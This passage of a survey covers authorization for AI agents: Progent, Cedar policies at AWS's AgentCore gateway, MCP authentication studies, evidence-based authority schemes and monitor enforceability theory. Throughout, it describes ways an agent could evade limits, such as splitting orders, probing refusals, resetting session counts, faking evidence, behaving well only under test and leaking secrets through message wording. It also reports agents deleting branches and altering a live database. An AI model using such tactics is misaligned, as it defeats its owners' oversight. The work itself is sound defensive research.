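The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent on as with it off. Most of the ASB failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

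*Progent* reports its main results from a setting in which the system approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0 percent attack success rate is therefore due mainly to the policies being narrow in the first place, rather than to anyone refusing expansions. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, attack success fell to zero. Only 6 percent of revisions were expansions, so reviewing them would have taken little work.

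These are old models by the standards of late 2026, and the newer ones in the table already resisted most of the attacks without help. The attacks also come from outside text, so they don't test an agent that is looking for a way around the policy.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes an earlier version of Progent for covering only tool calls, which lets an attacker manipulate what the agent writes to its user. It also warns that planted text could cause a revision to loosen the policy. The solver check guards against this only if the approver refuses bad expansions. Shi and colleagues accept the criticism about covering only tool calls, and add that Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer one seller's product.

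Developers can build Progent into the agent framework, where it covers every tool. Users can instead run it as a proxy without changing the agent's code, but the proxy doesn't cover tools built into the agent.

### Cedar at the AgentCore gateway

AgentCore's policies use Cedar, an open-source language from AWS. The feature became generally available on March 3, 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A rule for the restocking job might be:

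```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments___pay",
  resource
) when {
  principal.hasTag("task") &&
  principal.getTag("task") == "restock" &&
  context.input.amount <= 200
};
```

The gateway refuses a call unless a rule permits it, and a "forbid" rule overrides any "permit". The task label in this rule comes from the login token, which the model cannot change, but the amount comes from the call, which the model writes. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* draws this distinction and recommends treating the model as an untrusted actor. As another AWS guide shows, an administrator can also switch off a tool for everyone with a single forbid rule. This is the simplest form of revocation, and it makes the next call to the tool fail.

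Even short rules can be written incorrectly. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* has an example in which one user may issue refunds of "$500 or less", but the rule beneath it tests for an amount below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

Plain Cedar gives the same answer to the same request regardless of what happened before. This makes policies easier to analyze in advance, but the rule above would permit a $200 payment ten times in a row. AWS addressed this in the summer of 2026 with Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier calls. A rule can require that an approval came back within the past hour, or keep a running total below a limit. This gives the gateway something close to UCON's mutable attributes, although the system derives them from an event log.

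The new rules have to account for calls made in parallel. In an AWS example that InfoQ recounts, an agent sends three $2,000 transfers at once under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up completed transfers permits all three because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requests refuses the third.

A second weakness is that each session counts as a separate use. AWS's documentation for this feature, *Temporal policies*, explains that the history belongs to a session, the caller supplies the session's identifier, and a new session starts a new count. If the agent's own code chooses the identifier, the firm's $500 budget becomes $500 per session. To prevent this, the firm would have to assign the identifier from software that the agent cannot alter.

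The feature has two other limits for long tasks. A rule can look back at most 24 hours, so it can't track a weekly total. And when an administrator adds or changes one of these rules, the system ends every open session that depends on them, and the agent has to start a new one with an empty history. If the agent has spent $280 when the owner cuts the limit from $500 to $300, the count restarts and the agent can spend another $300.

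AWS has also widened what the gateway checks. Since June 2026, policies can use the results of its content filters, as AWS describes in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports fine-grained access control* (2026), it extended the checks in August to twelve operations on an agent's stored memory, so a company can keep one user's agent from reading what another user's agent has saved.

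In December AWS previewed Greenlight, a service that turns a company's written rules into fixed checks and uses mathematical logic to verify that agents cannot break them. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) presents it as an alternative to having people review each important decision. KBY Technologies points out that a strictly enforced rule can still be wrong.

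### Should a refusal give its reason?

When the system refuses a call, it can return a bare error or an explanation. *Why Authorization Is the Hard Problem in Agentic AI* treats a refusal as a signal that steers the agent's next plan. By default, Progent returns an error message that gives the reason, repeats the user's task, and suggests trying other tools or arguments. In the email example, the agent learns that it may not forward the inbox and then posts the summary.

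Explaining a refusal helps an honest agent. If the purchasing agent asks to buy a $150 shredder and is told it has $100 left, it can look for a cheaper one. Without the explanation, it might repeat the request, try another supplier, or abandon the order.

But an agent that wants to avoid the manager can also use the explanation "orders above $200 need the manager's approval" to evade the rule by splitting its orders. Withholding the reason gives limited protection, because the agent can ask for $300, then $280, then $260, until a request succeeds, with no penalty for the refusals.

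The firm could decide rule by rule how much to tell the agent about a refusal. It loses little by repeating limits the agent already has, such as the remaining budget and the two permitted addresses. It has more reason to withhold what raises the alert level, since knowing this would help an agent avoid detection. The firm should also count refusals in a mutable attribute, and the system could suspend the task after five until a person reviews it. That would slow down an agent probing for limits and catch one that is merely stuck in a loop.

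When an agent requests the list of available tools, AgentCore's gateway leaves out any that the policy would always deny. This prevents some refusals, but it doesn't help with tools that the agent may use only within limits, which the agent has more reason to probe.

Progent's low attack rates come from tests in which agents received reasons for refusals, so the explanations did not undo the defense there. But the attackers had written their instructions in advance and could not adapt them to the refusals, while a capable agent with its own goal could adapt its actions.

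### How many tools have any check at all

All of these systems assume that calls pass through them, but many tool servers on the public internet accept calls without checking who sent them. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live MCP servers by contacting 28,715 candidate addresses collected from two search engines for internet-connected machines. Of the live servers, 3,233 (40.55 percent) offered their tools without any authentication, 2,312 used a fixed token or key, and 2,428 used OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password.

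The 40.55 percent figure needs some care because most of the open servers the researchers randomly sampled were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. However, one was a company's internal customer system, from which anyone could retrieve more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

The same study tested 119 of the OAuth servers in depth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. These 119 were not a random sample. The researchers started with the 1,118 servers that let a new program register itself automatically, then removed duplicates, servers that didn't work, and 316 that they couldn't test because of strict company access controls. Those 316 may well be better protected than the rest. The finding therefore does not show that all 2,428 OAuth servers have flaws.

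Flaws related to automatic registration were the most common, appearing in 96.6 percent of the servers tested. In one attack, an attacker registers a program whose return address is the attacker's own website, then sends a victim a login link. If the victim approves, the server sends the attacker the code that unlocks the account. Rechecking permissions at every call would not stop the attacker, who now holds a valid token and would pass each check on the victim's attributes.

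In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) went further in July 2026 by actively testing the tools on 414 public servers, and found that 91.8 percent lacked OAuth. In Zhou and colleagues' data, about 70 percent did. The 40.55 percent figure is not comparable with these, since a server without OAuth may still require a key. Padilla also counted, across the 640 servers he confirmed, 687 tools that could run system commands without access controls. Of 464 servers live in one survey, 41.6 percent had vanished three days later, which makes it hard to keep an accurate list of tools and what they do.

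These studies measure whether servers authenticate callers. Complete mediation requires much more, because a server may authenticate every caller and still carry out any payment the caller requests. If a firm has its own gateway, an agent that can reach an open server directly can bypass it. The studies also leave out MCP servers on users' own machines, which typically run with all of the user's permissions.

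### What the standards cover so far

Standards now cover part of this. With each revision, MCP has adopted more work from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, including OAuth. The first version of MCP did not require authentication. As Zhou and colleagues recount, the March 2025 revision adopted OAuth for connections over the web, and the June revision required servers to reject tokens meant for another server. The November revision made a published description the preferred way for a program to identify itself, with automatic registration as a fallback.

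Zhou and colleagues call OAuth mandatory under these rules, while Padilla calls it optional. Both can be right if the rules let a server choose whether to authenticate callers but require OAuth when it does.

The IETF standards that MCP uses cover how a program registers, where it obtains a token, and which server should accept that token. They do not cover how much of its budget an agent has left or who receives its messages, so a tool server could follow every MCP revision and still let the purchasing agent send the price list to anyone. Wei and Xiong report that NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has begun work on identity and authorization for software and AI agents. They complain that the industry is standardizing the connections before it has agreed on what an agent's authority consists of.

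## Who supplies the facts and the rules

A decision point can work as designed and still approve the wrong payment if it reads a false attribute or applies a badly written rule. Park and Sandhu assumed that every attribute has a trusted source. With an agent, someone has to check that assumption for each attribute, because the agent, or anyone whose text it reads, may be able to change the value.

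### Four origins of an attribute

| Origin | In the restocking job | How the agent could influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Set by an administrator | task is open; the two permitted addresses | edit the record, if it has write access, or persuade the person who edits it |
| Computed from use | budget left | spend money, or exploit whatever raises the balance again |
| Reported by a monitor | alert level | avoid what the monitor looks for, or tamper with what it reads |
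| Inferred by a model | whether an order is for office supplies | word the order to suit the model |

Attributes set by an administrator are the hardest for the agent to change, if the firm stores them where the agent cannot reach them. But if the mail rule looks up the order desk's address in the supplier files, anyone who can edit those files can redirect the mail without changing the rule.

The agent is supposed to lower its budget but not raise it, so whatever raises the balance needs as much protection as the balance itself. Suppose the system credits $180 back when the agent files a cancellation, without waiting for the supplier to return the money. The agent could order $180 of paper, file a cancellation that the supplier ignores, and spend the $180 again.

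Risk, intent and purpose usually have to be inferred, and the agent has the most influence over these inferences. Suppose the firm allows payments only for office supplies, and a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) reads each order's description. The agent writes both the description and the amount. The agent gains nothing by misstating the amount, because the payment service charges whatever amount the call contains. But it can describe a gift card as "printer accessories", and the payment still goes through.

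The firm can limit this problem by using inferred attributes only to take authority away. If the classifier can block a payment but can't raise the budget or add an address, an agent that deceives it can still do only what the rest of the grant allows.

### Turning test results into current authority

An owner usually gives an agent more freedom because it did well in tests. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, makes those test results an input to the access decision, so that the agent loses some of its freedom when the results no longer fit the situation. The method, ACCA for short, has five steps:

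1. The system gathers evidence about the agent, such as test results and monitor reports. It keeps only evidence that is valid (it has not expired, for example) and applicable, meaning that present conditions match the assumptions behind it.
2. The evidence that remains supports claims, such as "this model trades reliably".
3. A policy turns the supported claims into the agent's current authority, which covers permitted actions, value limits and required approvals.
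4. A ceiling set by the owner caps the result. Good evidence can restore authority under the ceiling but cannot raise the ceiling.
5. If current authority has changed, a version number called the epoch rises by one. Every approved action carries the epoch in which the system approved it, and the enforcement point rejects the action if that number is no longer current.

The first step separates validity from applicability, which are easy to confuse. A test run in a calm market is still valid during a crash because it remains a true record, but it is no longer applicable because it is little help in predicting how the agent will trade.

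Shajari tried this on an open-source trading program. The owner's ceiling was $30,000 per order, and the market moved from normal conditions to unfamiliar ones and back:

| Epoch | Market | Test evidence | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | normal | valid and applicable | place live orders of up to $10,000 on its own |
| 2 | outside the tested conditions | valid but not applicable | propose simulated orders of up to $1,000, which a person must approve |
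| 3 | normal again | valid and applicable | trade as before |

The agent's model, tools and credentials stayed the same throughout, and nobody edited the policy.

The epoch matters when action is delayed after approval. In Shajari's illustration, the system approves an order under epoch 41 and puts it in a queue. Before the order goes out, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit and the epoch rises to 42. A program that treats the queued order as already approved would still send it, but an enforcement point that compares epochs rejects it, and the order needs a new decision under the lower limit.

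The evidence for ACCA is 48 scenario tests in one trading setting. In the test closest to the queue example, the program presented an approval from epoch 1 after the epoch had risen to 2, and the gateway rejected it before it reached a simulated broker. Another test changed a dashboard's color theme, which correctly did not change the epoch. A third gave two policies the same evidence after the same market change. The cautious policy cut the agent's limit to $1,000 and barred live trading, while the more tolerant one let it keep trading live up to $5,000. A person therefore still has to choose how much risk to accept, because such evidence doesn't by itself determine how much authority an agent should have.

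Shajari wrote the framework, the software and the tests. The tests fed each change directly into the system, so they show that the software responds correctly once a change has been reported to it. In practice, the old authority stays in force until a monitor detects the change, or longer if nobody declared in advance which evidence depends on it.

A monitor can also do harm by reporting too much. Shajari describes "authority-denial" attacks, in which someone supplies evidence of apparent problems so that the system keeps reducing the agent's authority. An outsider who could raise the firm's alert level at will could stop the restocking without gaining access to anything.

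### Earning authority under a fixed ceiling

If good evidence can increase an agent's authority, the agent has a reason to produce good evidence. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (July 2026), Zhang and Zhang worked out what an owner can still guarantee when the agent has this incentive.

In their model, a grant fixes a ceiling B, the full set of effects that the agent could ever be allowed to cause under that grant. At any moment, only part of it, the active authority P, is in force. The system can shrink P freely. It can expand P only when specified evidence is present, and it always applies the same cap:

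P = P_proposed ∩ B

Anything in the proposal that lies outside B drops out. Only a new grant from the user can change B.

Suppose the purchasing agent's ceiling lets it pay any of three suppliers, but only one is active at first. The system activates the second supplier after ten orders without a complaint, and the third after ten more. An honest agent meets these conditions by doing its job, but an agent trying to pay the third supplier can also meet them by placing twenty tiny orders for paper clips. The firm should therefore set the ceiling on the assumption that the agent will become able to use all of it.

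Zhang and Zhang prove the corresponding guarantee with a chain of inclusions for any permitted action a by an agent in state S:

Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B

An action's actual effects lie within the effects the monitor evaluates when approving it, which lie within active authority, which lies within the ceiling. The last two inclusions hold because the monitor enforces them. The first is an assumption, and it fails if a tool does more than its description says. The proof also assumes that every protected effect passes through the monitor, that the agent can't alter the monitor, and that an agent can't pass on more authority than it has.

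This chain doesn't use the evidence requirement, so the guarantee holds even if the agent fakes all its evidence. It also means that evidence the agent can produce by itself never gives a guarantee tighter than B. Such evidence can still reduce accidents, because a clumsy agent will fail to qualify. A tighter guarantee requires some step to depend on something the agent cannot bring about, such as a countersignature from the bookkeeper or a test run by an independent evaluator.

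The argument counts against schemes that remove the last limit once an agent has a good enough record. Zhang and Zhang point out that if the agent can produce the record itself, the owner is guaranteed only that the agent's authority won't exceed the highest level it can reach, whatever its level today. Taking away authority the agent hasn't used lately doesn't change this, since the agent can earn it back the same way.

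### Changes that should void an old grant

A grant also depends on facts about the agent that received it. The firm may have tested the purchasing agent with one model, one set of tools and an empty memory. Six weeks later the agent may have a new model and a file of notes to itself, though its token is still valid. Zhang and Zhang add a second test, the "transition envelope", which lists the kinds of change the grant may survive. If any other kind of change occurs, the system suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action is well within the ceiling.

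They sort the relevant changes into six overlapping classes:

| Change | Example | Why the old grant may no longer fit | Typical response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control state | a new model, instruction, skill or stored memory | a different process now picks the actions | re-examine the agent; continue only if the grant allows this kind of change |
| Capability | a new tool or credential, or new code behind an old tool | calls may have new effects | recalculate authority, then reduce it or ask for a new grant |
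| Delegation | a new sub-agent | the user never evaluated it | give it narrower authority, tied to its subtask |
| Task phase | from drafting a message to sending it | the next action may be harder to undo | require separate authority for each phase |
| Trust context | text from a web page or email becomes a standing instruction | an outsider may now steer later actions | track where the text came from and review high-impact actions |
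| Enforcement | a weaker sandbox, log or approval rule | the safeguard that made the grant acceptable may be gone | refuse, and accept such changes only from outside the agent |

Simpler tests miss some of these cases or react to too much. If a system tied the grant to an exact fingerprint of the agent's state, an agent that saves a note after every order would lose its grant each time. A system that watched only the list of tools would miss a planted instruction in the agent's memory. It would also miss the move from drafting to sending, because no part of the agent changes.

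ACCA handles the same events more gradually. If the owner replaces the trading agent's model, tests of the old model no longer apply, and the agent's authority shrinks until someone tests the new one. Zhang and Zhang's method is stricter, but the monitoring it requires is difficult. A note such as "this supplier delivers on Tuesdays" is harmless information, while "always confirm orders with this address" will steer later actions. A person or a program has to tell them apart, and if a model does it, the transition envelope depends on an inferred attribute. Zhang and Zhang give a formal argument but no measurements, so it is unknown how often their test would suspend a grant unnecessarily.

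### Rules that a language model writes

An agent may do dozens of different tasks a week, and few owners will write a policy for each. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents an early solution, Conseca, which was built at Google. A language model writes a policy for each task before the agent starts, and ordinary code then checks every action against it. The model receives the user's request, the tool documentation and any other information the developer has marked as trusted, such as the user's address list. It does not receive the contents of emails or files, so text planted in them can't affect the policy. Every rule comes with a plain-English reason that a person can review.

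For the request "get unread emails related to work and respond to any that are urgent", the model barred the agent from deleting mail and let it send mail only from the user's account, only to work addresses, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. The address rule limits who can receive the agent's messages. The subject rule is much weaker because the agent writes the subject line and can put "urgent" in any message.

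Tsai and Bagdasarian compared four settings on 20 file and email tasks:

| Policy | Tasks completed, of 20 | Blocked inappropriate actions? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | no |
| Fixed, allows everything except deletion | 12.2 | no |
| Fixed, forbids every change | 0.0 | yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | yes |

The last column is based on a single planted email, which asked the agent to forward messages about urgent security problems. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one where the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The agent used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model several generations old, so the completion rates are mainly of historical interest.

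A policy writer that never sees untrusted text can't handle some requests, though. If the user asks the agent to do whatever the manager's email requests, the policy writer can't know which actions to allow, because it can't read the email. Progent's policy writer can read such text, and the solver catches any expansion of the policy that results. As a further precaution, Shi and colleagues first have a model decide whether the policy needs an update, without showing it the result of the latest tool call. They also tried different models as the policy writer, and the attack success rate stayed below 5 percent with each.

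### How often those rules are wrong

Models do much worse when researchers check the actual policies. In *RAISE*, Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) gave models written access requirements and asked for policies in Cedar, the language that AWS's gateway uses. A solver then checked each policy against a list of what it must and must not allow. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar in 97.87 percent of the 375 test cases, but only 33.60 percent of its policies passed every check. Claude Opus 5 always wrote valid Cedar and passed every check in 30.67 percent of cases.

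One of their examples shows how such an error happens. A company lets its finance managers make payments only during business hours. Each invoice also needs prior approval, unless the manager sends the request from the company network. Writing the network exception as a separate rule is natural, but it also lets managers on the company network pay at midnight, which the requirement forbids.

The models had one attempt, with no feedback from the solver. They passed about 70 percent of the individual checks, so many of the failed policies were partly right. The requirements combined roles, thresholds, time limits and exceptions, which may make them harder than a grant for one small task. Training on verified examples helped, but the best of the resulting models got only 48 percent of the policies fully right.

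In another policy language, Rego, the errors often made policies too permissive. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports that a model writing rules in a single pass got them wrong for 62.5 percent of the policies meant to deny something. When access depended on who owned a record, the model left that condition out 60 percent of the time. A typical error turned "the assigned nurse" into anyone with the role of nurse. The same error in the purchasing agent's grant would turn "the supplier's order desk" into anyone who works for the supplier.

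People also make mistakes when choosing permissions. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) compared a model's choice of permissions with human labels for 60 records. The full set of permissions matched in 68.3 percent of the records. Reviewers then examined the 20 individual disagreements and blamed the human labels for half of them, which raised the match rate to 85.0 percent.

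Progent's low attack success rates are compatible with these high error rates. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers counted a policy as wrong if it failed any check, but a planted instruction succeeds only if the policy is wrong about the particular call the attacker wants. An agent with its own goal is in a better position than the attacker because it can look for errors in the policy.

A layer of hand-written rules limits what such an agent can find. Shi and colleagues let an organization set fixed rules that take priority over the ones the model writes, so a call the fixed rules forbid stays forbidden whatever the model adds. The firm could write one short rule that forbids mail to all but the two permitted addresses, and leave the details of each task to the model.

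### Letting a model approve each call

Some products have a model judge each call instead of using a written policy. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which classifiers approve actions in place of the user. Anthropic describes it as a middle ground between manual review and no safeguards. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction and one that attempted changes to a live database. In August 2026, auto mode became the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, while Enterprise customers still had to turn it on.

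People who have to approve every call by hand get tired of it and click "always allow". Using a classifier avoids this problem, but *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) argues that a classifier's decisions are hard to audit, hard to adapt to a particular user, and not guaranteed to be the same each time. With Conseca, the owner can at least read the policy before the agent starts.

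An alternative, ConLeash, builds its rules from the user's answers. When an agent first tries to search for a file, the user can allow searches in that file's folder instead of allowing the search tool everywhere. Later searches in that folder need no further approval, but a search of the whole home directory does. On 984 recorded sequences of tool calls, ConLeash let through 98.3 percent of harmless calls and caught 99.4 percent of calls that went beyond what the user had agreed to. On 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such calls, or 95.5 percent.

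All 16 participants in a user study trusted ConLeash more than approval by a model, but this doesn't show which approach makes fewer mistakes. ConLeash also treats the user's answers as correct, so it inherits any error of judgment the user makes.

### When the agent recognizes the test

Both ACCA and earned authority rely on an agent's past behavior to predict what it will do next. That prediction is weaker if the agent behaves differently when it believes someone is testing it.

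If an agent can tell tests from real work, its owner can't tell from good test results whether it also behaves well in real work. Suspecting a test doesn't necessarily change how an agent acts, and an agent that always suspected one might behave well in real work too.

ACCA's two conditions don't detect this problem. The test result is authentic and current, and the market is just like the one in the test, so the evidence is valid and applicable. Shajari acknowledges this and suggests a third condition, that evidence be representative of how the agent acts in real operation, but has not built or tested it. An independent evaluator doesn't solve it either, because although the agent can't forge its score, it still decides how to act during the test.

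Records of real work are better evidence than staged tests, because the agent's actions have real consequences. However, an agent waiting for a larger opportunity could handle small orders honestly for months. A bad result is a strong reason to cut an agent's authority, since the agent misbehaved even though it may have suspected a test, but a good result is a much weaker reason to expand it. The owner should set the ceiling no higher than the loss they could accept if all the good results were misleading.

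## What the policies can and cannot say

An owner can enforce a ceiling only by turning it into rules that a decision point can evaluate. UCON can express many kinds of rule, including those of the older access-control models. But a firm might reasonably set requirements for its agent that no component can enforce just by monitoring the agent's actions.

### Older models inside UCON

Park and Sandhu show how much UCON can express by rewriting earlier models in its terms. Mandatory access control gives every user a clearance and every file a classification, such as "secret". Users may read files at or below their clearance but may not write to files below it, because people with lower clearances could then read secrets copied there. In UCON, the clearance is a subject attribute and the classification is an object attribute. The system compares them once, before use (preA0), to decide whether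 to allow the request.

Role-based control also needs only preA0. A user's active roles are a subject attribute, and the roles entitled to a permission are an attribute of the object and the right together. The system allows access if an active role equals or outranks an entitled one.

In discretionary access control, owners decide who may use what they own. UCON can store their decisions as an access list on the object or as capabilities on the subject. The two usually allow the same access, but Park and Sandhu point out that they differ when the system counts uses. With access lists, a group of subjects shares one count, so a limit of ten payments could cover all the agents in a purchasing team. With capabilities, the count is for a group of objects, so the limit could cover one agent's payments from a group of accounts.

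Chinese Wall rules, which keep a consultant from using one company's secrets to advise its rival, need attributes that change with use. Park, Zhang and Sandhu, in *Attribute Mutability in Usage Control*, write the reading rule like this, with the names simplified:

allowed(s, o, read) ⇒ company(o) ∈ companies(s) or class(o) ∉ classes(s)

Here companies(s) lists the companies whose files the consultant has read, and classes(s) lists the groups of competitors that those companies belong to. The consultant can read files from a company already on the first list, or from any company in a group not on the second. The system updates both lists when it permits a read, so once the consultant has opened one bank's files, it denies access to every other bank's.

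The same paper sorts the uses of mutable attributes into five kinds, which can overlap:

| Kind of policy | Example from the paper | In the restocking job |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive or inclusive attributes | whoever prepares a purchase order may not approve it (exclusive), or must also issue it (inclusive) | the agent may not approve its own large orders |
| Consumable or creditable attributes | a customer may burn a playlist to CD ten times; a nurse must observe five operations before taking part in one | the budget falls with each payment |
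| Immediate revocation | a call on a prepaid card ends when the credit runs out | a paid database session ends when its allowance runs out |
| Obligation | a first-time user must accept a license | the system records the manager's approval |
| Dynamic confinement | reading a secret file raises the user's working clearance, which bars writing to less secret files | after reading a confidential file, the agent may not send outside mail |

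The phone card needs three attributes: the balance, the time allowed and the minutes used. Before the call, the system divides the balance by the price per minute to get the time allowed. During the call, it counts the minutes used and ends the call if they exceed the time allowed. Afterward, it subtracts the cost from the balance. The balance is persistent, while the other two attributes are temporary and disappear when the call ends. A firm should keep its agent's budget in a persistent attribute. The session history at AWS's gateway works more like a temporary attribute, so a new session restores the full $500.

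### What a monitor can enforce

All of these rules concern acts that an enforcement point can block when the agent attempts them. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) establishes what any mechanism of this type can achieve. The monitor it describes watches a program's steps and stops the program when it is about to break a rule. The monitor has no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

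For an agent, a run is the sequence of actions it takes from start to finish. Schneider proved that a monitor of this type can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite point, after which nothing can repair it. Writing P(σ) for "run σ obeys the rule", the definition is:

if not P(σ), then σ has a finite beginning σ′ such that not P(τ) for every run τ that starts with σ′

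(The term has nothing to do with the "safety problem" of whether a subject could ever obtain a right.)

A liveness property is a rule that an agent can still satisfy after any finite sequence of actions, such as "the agent eventually sends the bookkeeper a receipt." However long the agent has gone without sending one, it still could, so there is never a point at which the monitor should step in.

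A hyperproperty is a requirement on a whole set of possible runs. Basin's lecture slides, *Enforceable Security Policies*, contrast it with a property of single runs. Rules about secrecy are often hyperproperties, because whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the agent would have written if the secret had been different.

Schneider describes enforceable rules with security automata, which consist of states and permitted moves between them. One of his examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. Adapted to the purchasing agent, it has two states:

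| State | Agent reads a confidential file | Agent sends outside mail | Agent does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing read yet | allow, and move to "file read" | allow | allow |
| file read | allow | no permitted move, so stop | allow |

The automaton runs alongside the agent and receives each action just before it happens. The action goes ahead if the current state has a permitted move for it. This is the dynamic confinement rule from the earlier table in another notation. Schneider also shows that a monitor that can return an error instead of stopping the program, as agent gateways do, can enforce exactly the same rules as one that always stops it.

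Schneider's result implies that monitors working side by side enforce all their rules together, so a firm can spread its checks over several places. The card issuer can enforce the budget while the mail server checks the addresses. However, each monitor has to recognize every form of the act it controls, and Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them deeply buried. The purchasing agent could send one through the mail tool, a web form, a script, or the delivery notes on an order.

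### Monitors that hold actions back

A monitor can enforce more policies if it is allowed to change what the program does. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions or insert new ones. An edit automaton can hold back an action while the program continues as if it had happened, then release it once the rest of the sequence proves acceptable. Databases handle transactions in a similar way.

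With this technique, a monitor can enforce some liveness properties. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a policy requiring any program that acts at all to eventually perform an audit. The monitor withholds every action until the audit arrives, then releases them all. In a "renewal property", an endless run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are valid. Edit automata can enforce any renewal property that allows an empty run and that a computer can check on finite runs. Every safety property is a renewal property.

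An edit automaton could in principle ensure that the purchasing agent sends the bookkeeper its receipts. Unlike a count of missing receipts, it would cover the last purchase too, because it would hold each payment until the agent had submitted the receipt, then release both together. But the receipt probably needs a confirmation number, which the payment service issues only after the payment is made. Ligatti and colleagues describe the same obstacle with email, where a monitor can't pretend to send a message, wait for the program to receive the reply, and then decide not to send the message.

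Their earlier technical report, *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003), implies that agents in general face this obstacle. It considers monitors that must let each valid action through before they look at the next. If the program can take actions in any order, such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, even if it can suppress or insert actions. The report recommends this strict requirement for interactive programs that need each action's result before they continue, which include agents that choose each tool call based on the last result. Holding actions back is therefore useful mainly when the agent doesn't need their results, as with a batch of outgoing notices.

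### Events that a monitor can only observe

A monitor cannot even enforce every safety property. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) divides events into those a monitor can block and those it can only observe, of which the passage of time is the clearest example.

One rule forbids any login for three time units after a failure. A monitor can't block the failure or the clock, but it can enforce the rule by blocking the login. Another rule requires the system to deliver within three time units of a request. This is also a safety property, because a missed deadline can't be repaired. But the monitor can't enforce it, because the event that breaks the rule is a clock tick, and until that tick the system was compliant, so there were no grounds for stopping it.

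Basin and colleagues give exact conditions for enforceability:

1. Every run that breaks the rule has a finite beginning that already makes compliance impossible, and that beginning does not end with an event the monitor can only observe.
2. An algorithm can decide whether any given finite run could still be part of a valid one.
3. A run in which nothing has happened yet obeys the rule.

If a rule is expressed as a finite-state automaton, a computer can test whether it is enforceable before anyone deploys it, although the test may be very slow for large automata. If the automaton also has an unlimited stack for memory, no algorithm can decide enforceability in every case.

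Whether an event is blockable depends on where the monitor is placed. If the purchasing agent pays through the bank's website and the firm finds out from the next statement, the firm's gateway can only observe that payment. The gateway then cannot enforce the $500 limit, though the card issuer still can.

### Five rules for the purchasing agent

These results give a verdict on five things that the firm might ask of its agent:

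| Rule | Kind of requirement | Can a monitor enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Spend at most $500 | safety property | yes, if it can block every payment |
| Send no outside mail after reading a confidential file | safety property | yes, if it can block every way of sending |
| Finish by Friday | safety property that the clock can break | no |
| Reveal nothing about file S through the wording of a message | hyperproperty | no, though it can enforce a stricter rule |
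| Read files only for the purpose of this order | depends on the agent's plan | no, though it can limit which files the agent reads |

The spending limit is the easy case because a single payment would take the total past $500, and the monitor can identify that payment from its amount and the running total.

The mail rule is equally enforceable but much cruder. It stops the agent from mailing out a secret, but it also stops the agent from ordering paper by mail if it read a confidential file that morning. The firm could respond by labeling fewer files as confidential, which would weaken the protection.

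A monitor can't enforce "finish by Friday", for the reason Basin and colleagues give. The firm can enforce "make no payments after Friday", but an idle agent satisfies that rule. The firm can also set an alarm for Thursday and hand the job to a person, which is sensible but doesn't guarantee that anybody finishes. Without the date, "finish the job" is a liveness property, and a monitor can't force an agent to do useful work.

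Checking the rule about wording requires comparing runs. Suppose file S contains the highest price the firm will pay for toner. The agent writes "Please quote for 40 boxes" if that price is high and "Kindly quote for 40 boxes" if it is low. Both messages look innocent, and a monitor that has only one of them can't detect that the agent would have written the other if the price were different.

Blocking messages can itself leak information. Schneider observes that removing some of a system's possible runs never breaks a safety property but may break a secrecy rule. For example, a filter might stop any message containing the firm's top price, $40. If the agent offers the supplier $38, $39, $40 and $41 in separate messages, every offer except $40 arrives, and the supplier can infer the top price from the gap.

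As Schneider notes, monitors said to prevent such leaks actually enforce a stricter rule that implies secrecy. For the purchasing agent, that rule could be the ban on outside mail after reading S, extended to payments and every other outward act. It would be effective, but an agent that needs the top price to negotiate could not do its job.

Akaichi and Kirrane include purpose among the conditions that a usage policy may contain, and give the example of a marketing company that may use data only for scientific purposes. A decision point can easily check a field that reads "purpose: restocking", but the field records what somebody declared, and the agent may read the file for another reason.

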